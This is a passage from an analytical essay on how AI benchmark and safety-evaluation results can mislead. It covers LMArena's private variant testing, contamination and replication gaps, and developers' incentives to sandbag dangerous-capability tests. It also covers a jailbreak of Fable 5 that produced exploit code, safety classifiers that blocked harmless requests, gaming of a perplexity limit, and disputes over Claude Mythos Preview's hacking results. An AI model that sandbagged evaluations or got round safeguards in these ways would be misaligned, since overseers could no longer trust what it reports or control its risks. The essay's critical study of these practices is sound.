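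Much of the difference disappears once real variation is separated from luck. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and the votes add an error of $\sigma$. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$, and on average a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. With $s = 25$ and $\sigma = 10$, the best of 20 variants looks about 50 points better than average, but only about 7 of those points are luck. Voters really do prefer the winner by the other 43. LMArena can therefore say that most of the gain reflects a better model. It is better at winning votes, though, and as Llama 4 showed, voters also reward formatting. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which they considered about equally good on internal tests, the scores were 1097 and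 1059, with nine models between them.

### Unequal data and new rules

Developers also get data from the Arena, because their models receive users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%. The Arena had also entirely or almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without telling their makers, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

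LMArena responded that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it shows the best models more often because users want them. It also said the paper undercounted open models, which LMArena put at 40.9% and the paper at 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models that are not fully open source but have downloadable weights brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

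LMArena has since changed its rules. It promised to mark some heavily pre-tested scores as provisional, and under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones, so this deals with much of the best-of-27 problem. A developer that offers a model early on the Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses what happened with Llama 4. The Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

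But developers are still allowed to test many variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Willison wanted a footnote giving the number of variants behind each top score. The current rules require none of this, so readers can't tell whether a model was its developer's only entry or the best of 27.

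### Test questions in the training data

A developer can also use the Arena's data to train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of academic questions, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style prompts but no better at academic questions.

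The paper's headline figure is a 112% improvement on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts on which another AI model judges the answers. LMArena objected, fairly, that this wasn't a gain on the Arena itself. Still, ArenaHard results closely track Arena rankings, and about 7% of users' prompts from December 2024 came back word for word the following month.

*Contamination* is the more extreme case, in which a model has seen the benchmark's own questions during training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores

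$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%.$$

Developers can inflate a model's scores unintentionally by training it on the test questions. Most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions, as Baack and colleagues point out, and copies circulate on the web, where developers get huge amounts of training text. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, when researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match an old set, several families of models scored materially lower on the new ones.

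Outsiders have trouble proving contamination in a particular model. They can search for strings of words that a benchmark and the training data share, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that such audits rely on partial knowledge of the training data. Paraphrased questions are even harder to find. Running the public benchmark again doesn't help, because the model will get the same score when an independent tester runs it.

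### What happens when outsiders repeat the tests

Repeating a test shows whether the developer reported the score correctly. Epoch AI did this for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
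| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That conclusion rests on only one benchmark and one model from each developer, and Mistral's figure came from an outside tester whose result the company had endorsed. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it would have missed a 3-point exaggeration about four times in five. Six of the seven figures that developers produced themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, though this could easily be chance.

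The seven figures are on average 1.1 points too high, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. An average exaggeration of 5 points on this benchmark is therefore very unlikely.

Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, matched 194 scores reported by developers across 15 benchmarks with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6, and the bias was similar for American and Chinese companies. Different test settings may explain much of the gap. A better scaffold can raise scores more on a programming task than on a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, and an outside tester who uses one standard setup for every model may fail to bring out the full ability of some of them. The matching is also uncertain, which makes the direction of the result more believable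 than its exact size. Donahue used AI models to decide which results were comparable, and an audit of the study found 27 methodological issues. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the study's account of its methods, describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, far below the reported 5.0.

Most benchmark scores have no second result to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Outside testers also disagree with one another, so these differences don't show that developers inflated their scores. The cause is hard to find because the settings needed to reproduce a result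 are often missing. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied practically none.

Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was accurate to within the margin of error, but its Arena score came from a different version of the model. Anyone with a modest budget can run GPQA Diamond's 198 public questions, so a false score would probably come to light. On the Arena, outsiders couldn't see the other 26 variants. This fits the prediction that distortion is smaller where claims are easier to check, although two cases can't establish it.

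Tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, show the same pattern in newer models. In July 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had called the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out, though it trailed the best American models. Two months earlier, CAISI had reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) recounts that the model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report than on CAISI's selection. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks too, however, and as an American agency it may like to see American models ahead. Keeping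 PortBench's questions private protects the test from contamination but also prevents DeepSeek from checking the 44%.

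## When does a developer gain by making a model look weaker?

A high score on a coding test helps a developer sell a model. Doing well on a test of hacking or weapons biology may impress some customers too, but it can also mean that the developer has to add safeguards, delay the release or keep the model from most users. These requirements begin at a capability threshold, and the developer usually designs the test for that threshold, runs it and decides what the result means.

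A developer whose model looks less dangerous could avoid much of the burden of strong safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests, blocked many harmless requests as a precaution. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

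The incentive is strongest just above the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million in lost sales and apply to any model that scores 60 or more on a hacking test. A developer whose model scores 62 saves $100 million by losing three points, which might only take a smaller token budget, while a developer whose model scores 40 gains nothing from a lower score. Now suppose the threshold is secret, and developers think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. Each point off a score in that range cuts the chance of crossing the threshold by one in forty, which saves an average of $2.5 million. Secrecy removes the large reward for scoring just below the threshold, but it gives many more developers a small reason to lower their scores.

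### Sandbagging, cheap tests and silence

A developer could respond to this incentive by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately getting or reporting a lower result than the model can achieve. For example, the developer could choose a prompt that it knows works badly. That would be dishonest even if the developer reported the resulting score correctly.

A developer can also get a low score without meaning to, because good elicitation takes time, money and skilled staff. An engineer who sees a poor score on a benchmark that matters for sales will probably look for a bug, but may find a poor score on a hacking test reassuring and not investigate. If people check only the disappointing results, the remaining errors will tend to be in the developer's favor.

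The number of attempts also affects how capable a model looks, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at tests of AI research ability, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. It later allowed only one, as Stein-Perlman (2025) recounts in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. A single attempt costs less to run and also makes the model look weaker, so the choice alone doesn't show why Anthropic made it.

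A developer that stays silent about an unreleased model makes no claim that could be false. Customers lose nothing, since they can't buy the model, but regulators and the public may underestimate what AI can already do. Like the investors in Dye's theory, they often don't know that there is a result to ask for. Rules that apply only at release don't change this. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related point that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of stronger ones. A developer may also have ordinary reasons for silence, such as unfinished tests or a wish not to alert its rivals.

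### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days, then release it first to "trusted partners" they chose with officials. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not make licensing mandatory.

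Anthropic released two versions of its new model a week later, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that applied export controls to both versions. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

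The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards), Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter invoked a power to control emerging technologies and cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

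Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, describes a bypass that gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, also found those flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

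Anthropic was therefore telling the government that Fable 5 had done nothing special. In the same post, it told readers that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Both claims can be true, though they may look tailored to different audiences. The claim about Mythos 5 concerns a model with few safeguards, while the claim about Fable 5 concerns what a particular technique got out of a heavily guarded version. Anthropic had a lot at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it chose the models for the comparison. Still, anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on those models.

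On June 26 the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

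The episode shows that a developer can lose a lot when its model looks dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could avoid that loss by understating what its model can do. The government acted on another company's report about a product already on sale, and a system card that claimed less would not have stopped Amazon's researchers from making the same findings.

Capability may not have been the deciding factor. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, capability doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government made the decision without a formal testing process or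 agreed threshold. If so, Anthropic could not have known what result it needed to stay below.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. It voluntarily showed the government what the model could do before launch. At the government's request, it then released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". Approval for a broad launch came about twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The preview led to a delay, though officials might have asked for the same delay without it.

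### A licence by another name

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner argues that the United States now licenses its most powerful models in practice, a case Conner made at length in the Center for American Progress article. No single step creates a licensing system, but the government now sets standards for these models, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use them. The export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat behind every later "voluntary" request.

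Critics with quite different politics agree that the arrangement is compulsory in practice. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it de facto licensing in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) adds that the government can impose licensing through its own purchasing.

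"Licensing" describes how the system has worked so far better than it describes the law. The order's disclaimer is explicit, and another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no basis in statute. The Commerce Department used a separate law against Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing that the directive exceeds the government's authority. Commerce had long held that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

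A developer that expects officials to delay a powerful model has a reason to make it look less powerful to them, whatever the policy is legally called. Government testing reduces the benefit of doing so, since officials can try the model themselves. But under the June order, the developer first chooses whether to ask if its unreleased model qualifies, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order also calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the government has kept the finished framework private. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). This secrecy makes it hard for developers to aim just below the threshold, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a developer that didn't ask about its model should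 have.

### What the risk reports leave out

Developers disclosed less about risks than about capabilities even before the June order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Twelve had tested their main model's capabilities before release and published the results at launch. Only four had done the same for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

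The index's category averages, 40% for capabilities and 32% for risks, are less informative than they look, because the average company satisfied about 1.6 of the four capability items and about 1.6 of the five risk items. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks (60%) than on capabilities (25%), so the incentive doesn't stop every company from reporting on risks. Also, a company that publishes no risk results has not claimed that its model is weak.

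Even when companies publish the results of risk tests, readers often can't tell what they mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria. No report fully described how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

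The format of a test can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with a single right answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, made the models identify every right answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them. This is poor evidence of sandbagging, because OpenAI disclosed which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

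Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added those scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind had concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. That may be right, since answering questions differs from making a weapon. But Stein-Perlman points out that the company did not say whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

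Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports from a few months of 2025, so their results may not describe current practice. They chose companies that were among the most open about these tests, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Stein-Perlman also collected cases in which better elicitation raised a score, and describes them as cherry-picked. Meta used hacking tests to argue that a model was not dangerous, but other researchers raised the model's score on one set of those tests from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model had no dangerous hacking ability, but its tests didn't show this. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about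 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. Google DeepMind made that correction itself, which a company trying to hide the ability would have had little reason to do.

A change in how Anthropic described a set of biology tests is harder to explain. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said it no longer considered the tests a valid way to rule out danger because models now did so well on them. In its Claude 4 report, it said its models were below the threshold but did not repeat the warning. Stein-Perlman allows that some choices like this may be justified, but Anthropic did not explain this one.

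The motive for understatement is well documented, but deliberate understatement is not. None of these works has an internal message, a witness or an experiment showing that a developer chose a weak test to stay below a threshold. Some evidence points the other way, since two developers made statements that went against their interest in looking safe. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

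Low-effort testing explains most of these cases about as well as sandbagging does. An outsider could try to tell them apart by rerunning the developer's hacking tests and the benchmarks it uses in marketing, with equal effort on both. If the developer's scores were lower than the outsider's only on the hacking tests, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation. That still wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the engineers might have stopped looking for bugs once they liked the result.

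Accidentally understating a model's abilities can do as much damage as doing so deliberately. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That conclusion therefore depends on not underestimating those abilities.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

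Some omissions have a good reason. A full description of how a tester drew out a model's hacking ability could help an attacker do the same, and a sample question about a pathogen might contain sensitive information. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous details and showing the complete material to an independent body, which can then state publicly whether the testing was sound. The STREAM audit accepts a statement of this kind in place of details that a company says it withheld for security reasons.

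OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found through AI research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On December 5, 2026, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

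The case for secrecy is strong here, because anyone who learned of a serious weakness could exploit it before others had replaced the affected software. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) also favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

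The companies disclosed that the findings exist, so outsiders at least know what to ask about. But they can't judge how impressive the findings are. Secrecy could hide an ability that would worry regulators, or make a modest result sound important. An agency that has seen the work could say roughly how serious it is without revealing the method. The NSA is an awkward choice because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and may have its own reasons for keeping a weakness quiet.

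### A limit based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

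$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a company would need to show its safeguards before its model's perplexity fell below an agreed level.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure because it needs no answer key and testers don't have to choose a scaffold or a number of attempts. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

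A simple trick shows how gaming could work. Suppose a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and gives each correct one a probability of one half. Its developer adds a last step that halves every probability and spreads the other half evenly over all the tokens. Each correct token now gets

$$\frac{0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5}{100{,}000} = 0.250005,$$

so the perplexity rises from 2 to almost 4. But the ranking of the tokens hasn't changed. Software that always picks the most likely token will produce exactly the same text as before, from a model that appears to predict much less well.

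A tester who could see all the probabilities could detect and undo this trick. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, is a harder problem. It can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and Kaplan argued that a perplexity limit would push companies to use more of it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, limits on the computing power used in training have a similar weakness, because training at the end that uses relatively little computing power can change what a model can do without crossing the limit.

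OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to whatever measure the industry chose, so each has a reason to prefer one that suits its own models. But Kaplan's objection about gaming doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, since anyone can check the arithmetic. Tech Policy Press recommends using any such trigger only as a first screen, together with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after the main training. Perplexity could be useful as that screen, as long as developers with a good result still had to run the other tests.

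## Did Anthropic exaggerate what Claude Mythos Preview could do?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release. Critics accused the company of exaggerating what the model could do, two months before the US government forced Fable 5 offline.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill from finding it, because it requires building a working attack, called an *exploit*. Much of the later argument came from treating the two skills as one.

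Anthropic said it restricted access because criminals with such a model could do great damage before software makers had fixed the flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, along with up to $100 million of free usage.

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of GPT-2's creators, so sceptics had an obvious comparison. But Anthropic's claims about software flaws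 are easier to check, because a software maker can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, while the harm from fake news is hard to measure.

### What each side had to gain

A reputation for having a uniquely powerful model helps a company attract customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic gave up much revenue by holding the model back. If the model wasn't ready for general release anyway, Anthropic lost little by restricting it and gained a lot of publicity.

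The partners got free usage and a head start on fixing their software. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also sell security products, which are easier to sell when people fear hackers.

Some critics had commercial interests too. Stanislav Fort, who ran the experiment that sceptics cited most, founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE would lose business if buyers believed that only Mythos could do this work.

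### Seventy-two per cent or four per cent?

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on launch day, reported that the model had built working exploits for flaws in the Firefox 147 browser in 181 of 250 trials, or 72.4%. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Critics replied that Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4% once Anthropic removed two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed.

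In Claude Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic reports that it gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran five trials from each group. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group the trial started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary that transcribes Anthropic's charts, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, while the rate that includes partial success barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%.

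The critics' figure is right, but the words "already fixed" add no information, because Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in the test. The model was free to choose which flaw to attack, and it kept choosing the two best ones, as a sensible attacker would. The 72.4% measures how reliably it could exploit the easiest target available, not what share of Firefox's flaws it could exploit, though a reader might easily confuse the two. Across the tests, the model fully exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

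The 4.4% success rate is a better guide to how the model performs once the easiest targets are gone. An attacker who can retry could still find that rate useful, since fifty independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

A more important limitation of both figures is that the test left out Firefox's extra defences, including its sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote. They also reported that the model had got past a browser's sandboxes in a separate case, but hadn't published the details.

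### Are there really thousands of flaws?

In April, nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and describing the rest publicly would have helped attackers. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card gave no count or list of the flaws and no false-positive rate (the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on just 198 manual reviews.

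Carlini and colleagues did extrapolate from 198 reports, in 89% of which human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. The problem is that the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent reviewers the flaws that looked most severe. If the reports had been chosen at random, 198 would have been enough, with a standard error of only about 2 points.

Anthropic offered a partial safeguard by publishing *hashes*, short codes computed from its secret reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash doesn't show whether the document contains anything worthwhile.

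Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave better numbers in a May 22 update. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. "Thousands" therefore looks right if the reviewed flaws are typical, although the reviewers rejected more than a third of the model's serious ratings. Anthropic's partners reported over ten thousand more flaws in their own software, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

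The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the data "fishy" because developers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic's update counts 75 patches. That is about 14% of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had told developers about, a much larger share than a comparison with 23,019 suggests. Anthropic said that most of the usual 90 days for fixing flaws remained, and that some overloaded volunteers had asked it to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and slow patching is poor evidence that the flaws aren't real, since reviewers had confirmed nine in ten.

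Schneier had a stronger case when he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. But he also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. A commenter pointed out that he couldn't know this without the data he said was missing.

### Could cheaper models have found them?

An experiment by Fort seemed to show that small, cheap models could also find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight such models the code containing two of these flaws. All eight spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

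The result spread widely, and people sometimes counted it more than once. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* listed it as Fort's finding and again as a separate finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting Fort's company.

Fort had given the models the right piece of code, sometimes with a hint. In a real search, a model also has to avoid flagging sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags 30% of the sound ones produces 10 real warnings and 2,997 false ones, so only about one warning in 300 is real. When Fort later tested the *repaired* FreeBSD code, only one of six models correctly classified it as safe in all three runs, and three models never did.

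Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional penetration tester, describes a harder test by the security company Semgrep, which gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files but not the right function. None of them found either flaw. Still, a good system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It’s Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three FreeBSD flaws publicly credited to Anthropic and three to AISLE in the same release cycle.

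Scans of whole programs also gave conflicting results. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that someone else ran the model on curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools.

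Those earlier tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, as Stenberg points out, so the easier flaws were gone. A short list could mean that Mythos was no better than those tools, or that curl had few flaws left to find. A short list also reflects well on curl, though nothing suggests that this influenced Stenberg's judgement. He praised AI scanners in general and said that Mythos might do better on other code.

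Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the model with finding 271 of the 423, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla assigns high ratings based on the type of crash, without building an exploit, and attackers usually need several flaws to get past the browser's defences, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over Firefox with that bug alone. Mozilla also published 12 of its bug reports, including some for flaws 15 and 20 years old, so that outsiders could judge their quality.

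Even the count is easy to misread, because Mozilla had bundled 316 internally found bugs into three CVEs, the numbered entries that public databases use for vulnerabilities. Someone who searched for 271 separate entries would wrongly suspect that Mozilla had made the number up.

In its May update, Anthropic noted that Mozilla had found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla attributes the increase both to better models and to improvements in its own system for running them, which it had first built around Opus 4.6, so the comparison gives the model credit for some of Mozilla's engineering. Palo Alto Networks' results are also hard to attribute to Mythos alone. The company found 75 bugs instead of its usual 5 to 10 a month, but Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that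 it used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Two versions with one name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

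The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

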